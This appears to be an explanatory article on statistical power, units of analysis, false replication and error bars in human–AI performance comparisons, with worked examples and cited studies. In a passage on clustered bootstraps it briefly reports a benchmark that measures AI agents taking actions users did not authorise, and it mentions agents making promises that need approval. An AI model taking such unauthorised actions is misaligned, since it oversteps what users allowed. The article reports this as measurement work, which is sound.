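# Comparing humans and AI systems on the same task: statistical power, non-significant differences and outlier models

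## What a human–AI comparison measures and what a significance test says

In a human–AI comparison, people and AI systems attempt the same tasks under the same scoring rules, so that researchers can see which side does better and by how much. Researchers have run such studies on exam questions, medical cases, forecasts, programming and other tasks. They usually publish a pair of averages and conclude that the AI did better, that the people did better, or that there was no significant difference. "No significant difference" is a technical phrase that means much less than most readers think.

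The human baseline is the measured performance of the people in the comparison. It is a useful standard only if the people and the AI did the same task. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that people should have the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools as the AI. They also argue for testing the whole system, including the model's prompt, tools and surrounding software, because results for the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model looks more intelligent inside better software, much as a person does with a calculator. Many of the systems now being tested are agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

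Matching the conditions for people and AI systems is difficult. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building software for a simulated business user, and two people also solved each task. They could question the same simulated user, they worked in the same development environment with a soft limit of four hours, and the same procedure scored their work. The paper compared each human attempt with the average of three successful agent runs and found neither side consistently ahead. But the people could also use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The human baseline is therefore the performance of people with AI help, which is reasonable to measure but may differ from how people perform without it.

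### Why claims of "human-level" performance matter

Governments, companies and regulators act on these comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models to inform government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, plots the models' scores on biology and chemistry questions against those of people with PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and every claim in that part of the report about models passing the experts depends on those two scores.

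Some safety rules also compare AI with humans. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines one of its critical levels as AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends much stronger security for a model at that level and requires a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before outside deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise rules out deploying models past certain thresholds until safeguards exist. One trigger for its highest threshold on AI self-improvement is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", as quoted in the critical essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Applying that trigger seems to require comparing an agent with scientists.

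Comparisons also influence decisions about deployment. In July 2025 the company Doctronic released a study in which its AI system matched the clinicians' diagnosis in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a treatment plan consistent with theirs in 99%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which in January 2026 announced a pilot in which the system renews prescriptions automatically.

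Claims that AI systems match or outperform humans often rest on weak evidence. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed the tests behind early claims of superhuman language understanding and concluded that the tests gave no real evidence for those claims, but that it could not claim the opposite either. That conclusion concerned the models of 2023, but some of the difficulty remains. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that whether a system counts as "human-level" depends on which benchmark the researchers chose and which people they sampled, often whoever was easy to recruit. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to publish the uncertainty around a human baseline and any differences between the test the people took and the test the AI took.

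### Twenty people, four agents, fifty tasks

Suppose 20 people and 4 agents attempt the same 50 tasks, or items. A run is one attempt by one system at an item or a whole test, and here each agent gets a single run at the whole test. (Real studies often need more runs. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, and AISI generally ran each task ten times per model.) A participant's score is the percentage of tasks solved. The people average 60%. The agents score 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%, for an average of 52%.

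| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 4 |
| Mean score | 60% | 52% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 12 | 10.3 |
| Standard error of the mean (points) | 2.68 | 5.16 |

The people scored 8 percentage points higher than the agents on average. The standard deviation describes the spread of scores within a group, roughly how far a typical member lies from the group's average. The standard error describes how much an estimate, such as that average, would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. For an average, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, which gives 12/√20 = 2.68 for the people and 10.3/√4 = 5.16 for the agents. The agents' scores are slightly less spread out than the people's, but their average is about twice as uncertain because there are only four agents.

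The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors: √(2.68² + 5.16²) = 5.8 points. The observed gap of 8 points is about 1.4 times this standard error.

A confidence interval gives the range of values for the true difference that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. With large groups, the range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With four agents, it extends about 2.6 standard errors, because four scores give only a rough idea of how much agents vary. The interval here runs from −7 to 23 points, so the agents might really be anywhere from 7 points better than the people to 23 points worse.

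The "95%" describes the method. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers computed such intervals in study after study, and the assumptions behind them held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, though people often read it that way.

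### The test and its threshold

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. In the example, this means that people and agents of these kinds would have the same average score if researchers could test unlimited numbers of both. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, gives nearly the same definition, illustrated with the difference between two group averages.

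Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives p = 0.23 for the invented study. If people and agents were equal on average, about 23% of repeated studies would produce a gap at least this large relative to its standard error, in either direction.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05, so this one is not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces the convention to two different approaches. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed 0.05 as a rough mark for results that deserved further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, with a cut-off fixed before the experiment, that would limit how often its users reached a wrong conclusion over many experiments. Modern practice mixes the two, and people tend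 to treat the p-value from one study as though it were that study's error rate.

Neyman and Pearson's rule can go wrong in two ways. A type I error, or false alarm, is a significant result when the two sides are equal. With a cut-off of 0.05, this happens in at most 5% of the studies where the null hypothesis is true, provided the other assumptions hold. A type II error, or miss, is a non-significant result when a difference exists. The 0.05 cut-off doesn't limit misses in the same way, because their frequency depends on the size of the true difference and how much data the study has. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

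### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.23 is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if people and agents are equal. It is not the probability that they are equal, because the calculation assumes they are. Estimating that probability would also require a view of how plausible equality was before the study.

A p-value also does not measure how large the gap is. Suppose the study had four times as many participants, 80 people and 16 agents, with the same averages and spreads. The gap would still be 8 points, but its standard error would halve and p would drop from 0.23 to about 0.01. A difference too small to matter in practice can therefore be significant if the study is large enough, and a small study can fail to detect a large difference. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) also warn medical researchers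 that a p-value under the threshold does not prove that a gap exists, or show whether it is large or matters to patients.

Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, participants judged six false statements about a significant result. All the psychology students accepted at least one, as did about 90% of the research psychologists and 80% of the people who taught methodology. Students and researchers also misread confidence intervals. In a Dutch study of 562 of them, about 2% recognised that all six statements about an interval were false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

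### Measuring the size of the gap

An effect size measures how big the gap is. The simplest is the raw difference, which here is 8 percentage points, or four tasks out of fifty. Whether that difference matters is a judgment that depends on what the tasks are.

Raw points on different tests cannot be compared directly, so researchers often report Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across the two groups. Here the pooled standard deviation is 11.8 points, so d = 8/11.8 = 0.68. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects, which puts this gap between medium and large. But d also depends on how varied the participants are. If scores in both groups had half the spread, d would double to 1.36, although the agents would still be only four tasks behind. A study that recruits very similar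 experts can therefore report a larger d than one that recruits a mixed crowd, even if the gap in performance is the same.

Burnell and colleagues prefer a third measure, the share of people whom a system outperforms. If the people's scores follow a bell curve, an agent scoring 52% would outperform about a quarter of them. This measure is probably the easiest for an outsider to understand, though it too depends on which people are included.

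All of these are estimates, so each needs a confidence interval. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* (2013) quotes the American Psychological Association's publication manual, which counts effect sizes and confidence intervals among the "minimum expectations" for the association's journals. "8 points, 95% interval −7 to 23" takes up little more space than "p = 0.23" and is far more useful.

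### What the example leaves open

The first of three remaining questions is what counts as the sample. The test above assumed an answer by treating each person and each agent as one observation. But the study also contains 50 tasks and 1,200 separate answers, 1,000 from people and 200 from agents. An analyst who treats every answer as an independent observation gets p = 0.04 from the same averages and can report that people significantly outperform agents.

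An 8-point gap with p above 0.05 would not show that the agents performed as well as people. A true gap of 16 points would fit these data just as well as a true gap of zero, since both lie 8 points from the observed result. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares nine agents with people at software reverse engineering, notes that a difference test "cannot show that two groups are the same" and uses non-inferiority and equivalence tests for that purpose.

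Finally, one agent that scored near zero could account for the whole gap. The four agents would average 52% if they scored 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%, but also if one solved a single task, perhaps because its software kept crashing, and the other three scored 68%, 68% and 70%. In the second case, the people would still lead by 8 points on average, although three of the four agents would have beaten the average person.

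## What counts as the sample: people, systems, tasks and repeated runs

The 8-point gap in the invented study gave p = 0.23 when the sample was the 24 participants and p = 0.04 when it was the 1,200 answers. The two calculations differ in their unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent observation.

In a human–AI comparison, the sample could be the people, the AI systems, the tasks or the repeated runs. If researchers repeated the study with different people, systems or tasks, or ran the same systems again, the gap between humans and AI would be a little different each time. The error bar has to include every source of variation that the conclusion generalises over. For example, it has to include variation between AI systems if the conclusion is about "AI" in general, but not if it is about one product.

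### Adding up the uncertainty

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent sources add up. For the difference between the average human score and the average AI score, the sum is roughly:

variance of the difference ≈ V(people) / number of people + V(systems) / number of systems + V(items) / number of items + V(runs) / number of runs

The standard error is the square root of the total. V(people) measures how much people's scores differ from one another, and V(systems) measures how much the systems would differ if each could average over many runs. V(runs) is the luck in a single run at the whole test. V(items) needs more care. A task that is equally hard for people and agents lowers both averages and leaves the gap alone, so V(items) measures how much the gap itself varies from task to task. (A complete formula has further terms, for example for particular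 agents being unusually good at particular tasks. Here the terms for people and systems absorb them.)

The people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so with 20 people they contribute 12²/20 = 7.2 to the variance. The agents' scores had a variance of 106.7, which mixes lasting differences between agents with luck. Suppose that one agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then 25 of the 106.7 is run noise and the other 81.7 is lasting differences. The two couldn't be separated in the invented study, because that takes at least two runs per agent. Suppose also that the gap between people and agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, since some tasks suit agents much better than others. The table shows what each source contributes to the variance, always with 20 people.

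| Design | People | Agents | Tasks | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 50 tasks, 1 run each | 7.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 agents, 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 7.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 4 agents, 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 7.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 16 agents, 50 tasks, 1 run each | 7.2 | 5.1 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 agents, 200 tasks, 1 run each | 7.2 | 20.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

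A hundred times as many runs would lower the standard error only from 7.2 to 6.8 points, because extra runs reduce only the run noise. Sixteen runs spread over sixteen agents lower it much more than sixteen runs spread over the original four, which would leave it at 6.9. Adding tasks also helps, slightly more than the table suggests, because a longer test measures each participant more precisely. The number of participants, tasks and runs a study needs depends on the smallest difference that matters.

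Scores can still vary widely between repeated runs of the same system. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that kept to the rules, a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. One run of each would have been weak evidence of which was better.

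But all those runs used a single task and were tested on flights from one year. When the researchers scored the same programs on the following year's flights, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The advantage of a larger model, which the researchers had tested in another 156 runs, fell from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations. More runs scored on the original year's flights would not have revealed either change.

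### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor fixed when the study includes every case the conclusion is about, and random when the cases studied stand in for a wider set. If the claim compares one particular model with people like those tested, the system is fixed. Other models are irrelevant to that claim, so the term for systems drops out of the sum. If the claim compares AI with humans in general, the tested systems are a sample from a wider set, so the term stays in.

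The same choice applies to tasks. The invented data can therefore support at least four claims, each with its own standard error:

| Claim | Sources of uncertainty | Standard error | 8-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 4 agents, on these 50 tasks | People, runs | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| These 4 agents, on tasks like these | People, tasks, runs | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Agents like these, on these 50 tasks | People, agents, runs | 5.8 | 1.4 |
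| Agents like these, on tasks like these | People, agents, tasks, runs | 7.2 | 1.1 |

The narrowest claim is statistically significant, with p of about 0.03, and the others are not. All four calculations are legitimate. A paper goes wrong when it computes the standard error for the narrowest claim and then words its conclusion like the broadest one. (The earlier test, with its standard error of 5.8, generalised to other agents but not to other tasks.)

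Treating AI systems as a random sample is always an approximation. Researchers don't draw models at random from a list of all models, and the leading ones come from a few companies that use similar methods. The population they represent is the set of systems that researchers would have chosen in the same way, so the result also depends on which systems belong in the study.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the equivalent problem with words in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would test many people on a short list of words and find, say, that people recognised one type of word faster than another. Their significance tests allowed for differences between people but not between words. A significant result therefore suggested that new people would show the same effect with the same words, but the researchers were making claims about the language as a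 whole.

Clark recommended testing the effect once across people (F₁) and once across words (F₂), then combining the two as min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), which is always smaller than either. If F₁ = 12 and F₂ = 4, min F′ is 3. The usual threshold in a large study is a little under 4, so an effect that was strongly significant across people would no longer be significant in the combined test. Test questions play the same role in AI evaluation as words did in Clark's analysis.

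To compare two kinds of scan, researchers ask several radiologists to read images from the same patients, and the result can depend on which radiologists and which patients are included. Radiologists call this a multi-reader, multi-case study. In 1992 Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published a method that treats both readers and patients as random, so its error bars apply to other radiologists and patients. A human–AI comparison has much the same layout, with people and systems as the readers and items as the cases.

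### One model answering 210 times

Running a model is cheap, so researchers can easily collect as many AI answers as they have human participants and analyse both sets in the same way. This is false replication, because it counts repeated outputs of one model as though each came from a separate participant. Ecologists call the equivalent mistake pseudoreplication.

A pilot study in Vitali and Banaji (2026), *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, is a clear example. In its scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and someone said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, to rate this person's fairness, accuracy and so on. They collected 210 responses from each model and compared them with responses from 199 people in a 2019 study.

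| | Responses | Mean rating (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199 | 2.28 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o | 210 | 1.81 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible rating on every scale in 99.5% of its responses. A t-test of its average against the midpoint of the scale gives t = 2,519, compared with 17 for the people. The t statistic measures a gap in standard errors, so a value this large is overwhelming evidence in the sense that it shows the model will almost certainly give the same answer if asked the same question again.

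The difference between GPT-4o and the people is significant in a t-test (p < 0.001) but not in a rank-based test (p = 0.49). Vitali and Banaji attribute the conflict to GPT-4o's narrow spread and put more weight on the rank-based test because the ratings are far from a bell curve. That choice is sensible, but both tests count GPT-4o as 210 participants instead of one.

For a claim about language models in general, the AI sample consists of two models, with averages of 1.00 and 1.81. People rated the person 0.9 points higher than the two models did on average, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 5. That interval is wider than the whole six-point span of the scale, so the 420 responses provide almost no information about models in general. Vitali and Banaji analysed the two models separately, and their results describe those two models well, but their title refers to large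 language models.

The pilot also repeated a single scenario, which is false replication of items. In a second pilot, the researchers changed the profession and asked who was more likely to hold the job. When a man and a woman had both put out a fire, Claude said that the man was more likely to be a firefighter in 61% of its responses, and GPT-4o never did. For construction workers, the figures were 1% for Claude and 44% for GPT-4o. Among people, the share was between 36% and 42% for every profession tested. A researcher who asked only about firefighters would conclude that Claude makes this judgment more often than people do, while one who asked only about butchers, where Claude's figure was 0%, would conclude the opposite. Asking either question a thousand times would make the researcher more confident in the conclusion without correcting it.

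### When 150 agents are two models

False replication is harder to spot when the agents work independently. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and asked each to test six hypotheses. The agents worked in isolation, wrote their own code and produced full research reports. The design follows an earlier project in which 164 human research teams all analysed one dataset, so the two samples can appear to be about the same size.

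Of the 150 agents, 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, and the model strongly influenced the choice of method. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether past returns predict later ones. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio instead. Overall, 58% of the agents used autocorrelation, but that figure depends on how many of each model the researchers ran. With 50 Sonnet agents and 100 Opus agents, it would have been about 29%.

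The agents also had less variety than you might expect from a group of 150. They all estimated trends by fitting a line over time. Among the human teams, 58% worked with relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent did.

Gao and Xiao ask how much the answer changes when someone deploys another agent, and 150 agents is an adequate sample size for that question. They report the two models' choices separately and caution against direct comparison with the human teams, because the data and most of the hypotheses differ. A test that used the 150 agents and 164 teams to compare AI with human researchers would have a sample of only two models on the AI side.

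### Scaffolds and models do not simply add up

Researchers sometimes increase the number of systems by running the same models in several scaffolds (the software around a model that turns it into an agent). Two models, each run in three scaffolds, make six systems, but these share parts, so they provide less information about AI in general than six unrelated systems would.

The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the model inside it. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, the order of three scaffolds reversed completely when the model changed:

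| Scaffold | With GLM-5.3 Flash | With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 |
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 |

Changing the model improved pi's score by 0.0095 and OpenCode's by 0.0003. The difference between those improvements is about three standard errors, so run noise alone probably doesn't explain it. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed the pattern after seeing the data, and it comes from one task, so they present it as a hypothesis to test. They found a similar pattern when they moved to a larger GLM model, where pi gained more than twice as much as the other scaffolds. That comparison reused the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs, so it is only partly independent evidence.

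If the pattern holds elsewhere, a ranking of scaffolds from one model may not apply to another. People might also beat a model in one scaffold and lose to it in another, and repeated runs in the first scaffold would not show this.

### Sixteen professors and 2,918 comparisons

The human sample can also look larger than it is. Stanford Law School's own announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, reports that professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons.

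The 2,918 comparisons in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) came from 16 contracts professors. They wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask, answered them, and judged anonymous pairings of a human answer with an AI one. The AI answers won 75.33% of the time on average.

On average, each professor made 182 of the 2,918 judgments and each question appeared in 73, so the judgments aren't independent. A professor who likes the AI's style will probably choose its answer in most pairings, and a professor who writes poor answers will lose most pairings. The same 16 professors wrote and judged the answers, so the study doesn't have 32 independent people. A standard error of 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 77%, would be correct only if all the judgments were independent.

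*The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on the study, reports that individual professors' win rates against the AI ranged from 3% to 51%. Among 16 people, a range that wide suggests a standard deviation of around 14 points, and so a standard error of about 3.4 points for the professors' average. That is four times the standard error when the judgments are treated as independent, and it widens the interval to roughly 68% to 83%. This estimate is crude because it is reconstructed from a range and ignores the variation between questions and between judges.

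The commentary also reports that all 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, with the lowest rate for any judge at 56% of cases. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, all 16 would lean the same way in only about one in 33,000 studies. So even counting each judge as one observation, there is good evidence that professors like these prefer the AI's answers to these questions.

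Generalising to other AI systems is harder because the professors judged only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both from Google. Gemini won 76% of its comparisons and NotebookLM won 75%. The similar win rates are mildly reassuring, but two products from one company are a poor sample of AI systems.

### Getting the error bar right

Pairing, in which people and AI agents attempt the same items, is usually the easiest improvement. The analyst can subtract the agents' success rate from the people's on each item and average the differences. Dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of items gives a standard error that accounts for the choice of items.

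Suppose that in the invented study, success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points for both people and agents, and that the two groups' rates have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the gap across tasks is then 30² + 30² − 2 × 0.5 × 30 × 30 = 900, the figure used in the earlier table. If people and agents had attempted separate sets of 50 tasks, differences in task difficulty would not have cancelled at all, and the tasks' contribution to the variance of the average gap would have doubled from 18 (900 / 50) to 36.

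Pairing results by task can narrow the margin of error considerably. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 15 tasks, with five attempts at each. They compared a model with a version of it compressed to save memory. The compressed version passed 77% of its attempts (interval 57% to 93%) and the full version passed 69% (interval 51% to 87%). Combining those intervals as if they came from unrelated tasks would give a margin of about 25 points either side of the difference, while the paired margin was 9 points. The study included no people, but the arithmetic is the same for comparisons that do.

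Clustered standard errors deal with observations that tend to go together, such as five attempts at one task or all the judgments of one professor. The ordinary formula treats each observation's deviation from the average separately. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

standard error = (1/N) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of deviations within the cluster)²]

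If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If all five attempts at a task succeed or fail together, the clustered standard error is √5 (about 2.2) times the ordinary one, the same as if the analyst had counted tasks instead of attempts. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends both clustered standard errors and paired comparisons for tests of language models.

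In García-Carrasco and colleagues' study, intervals that treated every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that treated each task as one observation. The gap was larger for some models, including the compressed model, which passed 58 of its 75 attempts. A standard interval based on 75 independent attempts runs from 67% to 85%, about half the width of the published one. The two differ this much because the model passed all five attempts on ten of the tasks, which account for 50 of its 58 successes. The later attempts at those tasks added almost no information about how it would do on new tasks.

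García-Carrasco and colleagues obtained their intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study. Their program draws 15 tasks at random from the original 15, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all five attempts at each task it draws. It then recalculates the pass rate, and does all this 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

Sometimes the right cluster is larger than a task. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether AI agents take actions that the user did not authorise. Its designers made its 201 office tasks from 47 templates by varying names, wording and other details, so the bootstrap resamples templates rather than individual tasks. Comparisons between two models use the same resampled templates for both, which preserves the pairing. DeepSeek V3.2 took unauthorised actions 16.4 percentage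 points more often than GPT-5.4, with an interval from 8.9 to 24.8. That interval accounts for how the difference might vary with other templates of the same kind, but not with other models.

For a human–AI comparison, the analyst would also redraw the people, and the systems too if the conclusion is about AI in general. The bootstrap works badly with very few systems. Four systems allow only 35 different redraws, and on average the bootstrap captures three quarters of the variance between them. Even with 15 tasks, García-Carrasco and colleagues call their intervals approximate and treat them as descriptions of that task set only.

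Mixed-effects models can handle people, systems and items in a single calculation. For right-or-wrong answers, a basic version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + AI effect + participant effect + item effect + item-by-AI effect

The AI effect is the gap that the study is meant to estimate. Each person or system has its own participant effect, and each item has its own difficulty. The item-by-AI effect allows some items to suit one side more than the other. The software estimates how widely the participant, item and item-by-AI effects vary, and uses those estimates to calculate the standard error of the AI effect. If systems make several attempts at each item, the analyst should add an effect for each combination of participant and item, so that the model doesn't count repeated attempts as new items.

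These models handle incomplete data well, such as when each professor answers only some of the questions. But they are easy to get wrong. An analyst who leaves out the item-by-AI effect assumes that every item shifts people and systems equally, which reintroduces Clark's problem and usually makes the error bar too small.

A statistical model also can't reliably estimate variation that the data barely contain. Vitali and Banaji couldn't straightforwardly reuse the mixed-effects approach of the original human study, partly because the AI models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. With two or four systems, any estimate of how much systems vary is very rough. It is usually better to treat so few systems as fixed effects, report each one separately, and name them in the conclusion.

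## How small a difference a test of agents can detect

A correct error bar also shows how small a gap the study could have detected. In the invented study, the 20 people led the 4 agents by 8 points, with a standard error of 5.8. If the true gap is 8 points and researchers repeated the study many times with new people and new agents, only about one repeat in five would produce a significant result.

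That one-in-five chance of detecting a real 8-point gap is the study's statistical power for a gap of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so they still miss a real difference one time in five. A study's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference it has a good chance, usually 80%, of finding.

### Why 2.8 standard errors

In a reasonably large sample, an estimated gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would land above the threshold and half below, so power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be far enough above the threshold that only 20% of estimates fall short of it. On a bell curve, 20% of values lie more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre. So:

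minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

Readers can work out a published study's minimum detectable difference by multiplying half the width of its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors) by about 1.4.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in language models' stored memories, applied the 2.8 rule to its own non-significant result. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.033 on its scale, but it observed a difference of 0.009. Detecting a difference that small would have taken 10 to 15 times as much data.

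The multiplier is larger in very small samples. With four agents it is about 3.5, so the invented study could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

### How many items a test needs

Many comparisons use pass/fail items. Suppose a person and a system each attempt a separate set of 50 items and pass about 60% of them. The variance of a single pass/fail result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.24/50 + 0.24/50) = 0.098, or 9.8 points. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable difference of 27 points. If both attempt the same 50 items and their item scores correlate at 0.5, the variance of the gap halves and the minimum detectable difference falls to 19 points.

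| Items per side | Separate items | Same items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points | 3.5 points |

The same formula gives the number of items needed to detect a given difference. To detect 5 points, each side needs 2 × 0.24 × (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 1,500 separate items, or about 750 if both sides share the same items. Halving the difference quadruples the number of items, and detecting a single point would take about 38,000 separate items per side or 19,000 shared ones.

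These figures are optimistic for most human–AI comparisons, because they cover only one particular person and one particular system.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent repeats the same benchmark. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two settings for the randomness of the model's output into 12 configurations. They ran each configuration through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual problems.

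The gap between a configuration's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One configuration scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who ran it once before and once after a software change could have reported a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because details such as rounding and how the computer groups requests still affect the output.

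A small variation between runs can determine whether an agent solves a task. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

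Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many times each of two agents must run the whole benchmark for a comparison between them to have 80% power. The standard deviations in the table are the lowest, median and highest they observed.

| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
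| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The calculation assumes that researchers already know the standard deviation, which they can't learn from one or two runs. The three models were also open models from 2025, and stronger agents may be more or less noisy.

### More runs cannot replace more items

The 36 runs in the table would be enough to detect a one-point difference on those 500 tasks, but not on software problems of that kind in general, because extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 500 of them.

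The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of tasks affects the result. One configuration passed 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. At that pass rate, a single run on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, counting variation from both the choice of tasks and the run. Since variances add, the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points.

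Suppose two agents like this one have success rates that correlate at 0.5 across tasks. With one run each, the minimum detectable difference for new tasks of this kind is about 7.3 points. With 36 runs each it is 4.3, and with unlimited runs it is 4.2. Reducing it to 2.1 points would require four times as many tasks, even with unlimited runs.

Miller's paper on error bars gives the general rule. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its score is:

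variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the variance from randomness in the answers, while adding questions also reduces the variance from differences in difficulty. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Tripling the number of questions, with one answer each, cuts it by the full two thirds.

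Repeated runs are still useful because they can expose a fluke with little extra work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test of two configurations of a coding system on five tasks. One configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely because of a single task on which it was 0.300 ahead. When Jarmak ran everything three times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the two configurations tied on that task every time. Jarmak notes that the second result covers only those five tasks.

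### A 14-point drop that was not significant

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day. Other language models played the agents' colleagues, who could press them for favours or withhold approval. An agent passed a task only if it did everything it should and nothing it shouldn't, such as promising a customer something that needed a manager's approval.

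To find out whether the scores depended on which model played the colleagues, the researchers tested three agents on 30 tasks, with three runs per task, and then replaced the colleagues' model. The pass rate of one agent, Kimi K3.1, halved from 28.9% to 14.4%, but this drop of 14.4 points (before rounding) was not significant (p = 0.059).

That p-value is corrected for the study's six such comparisons. Without the correction, it would be about 0.01, and a paper that made only this comparison could have reported that the choice of colleagues affects the agent's score.

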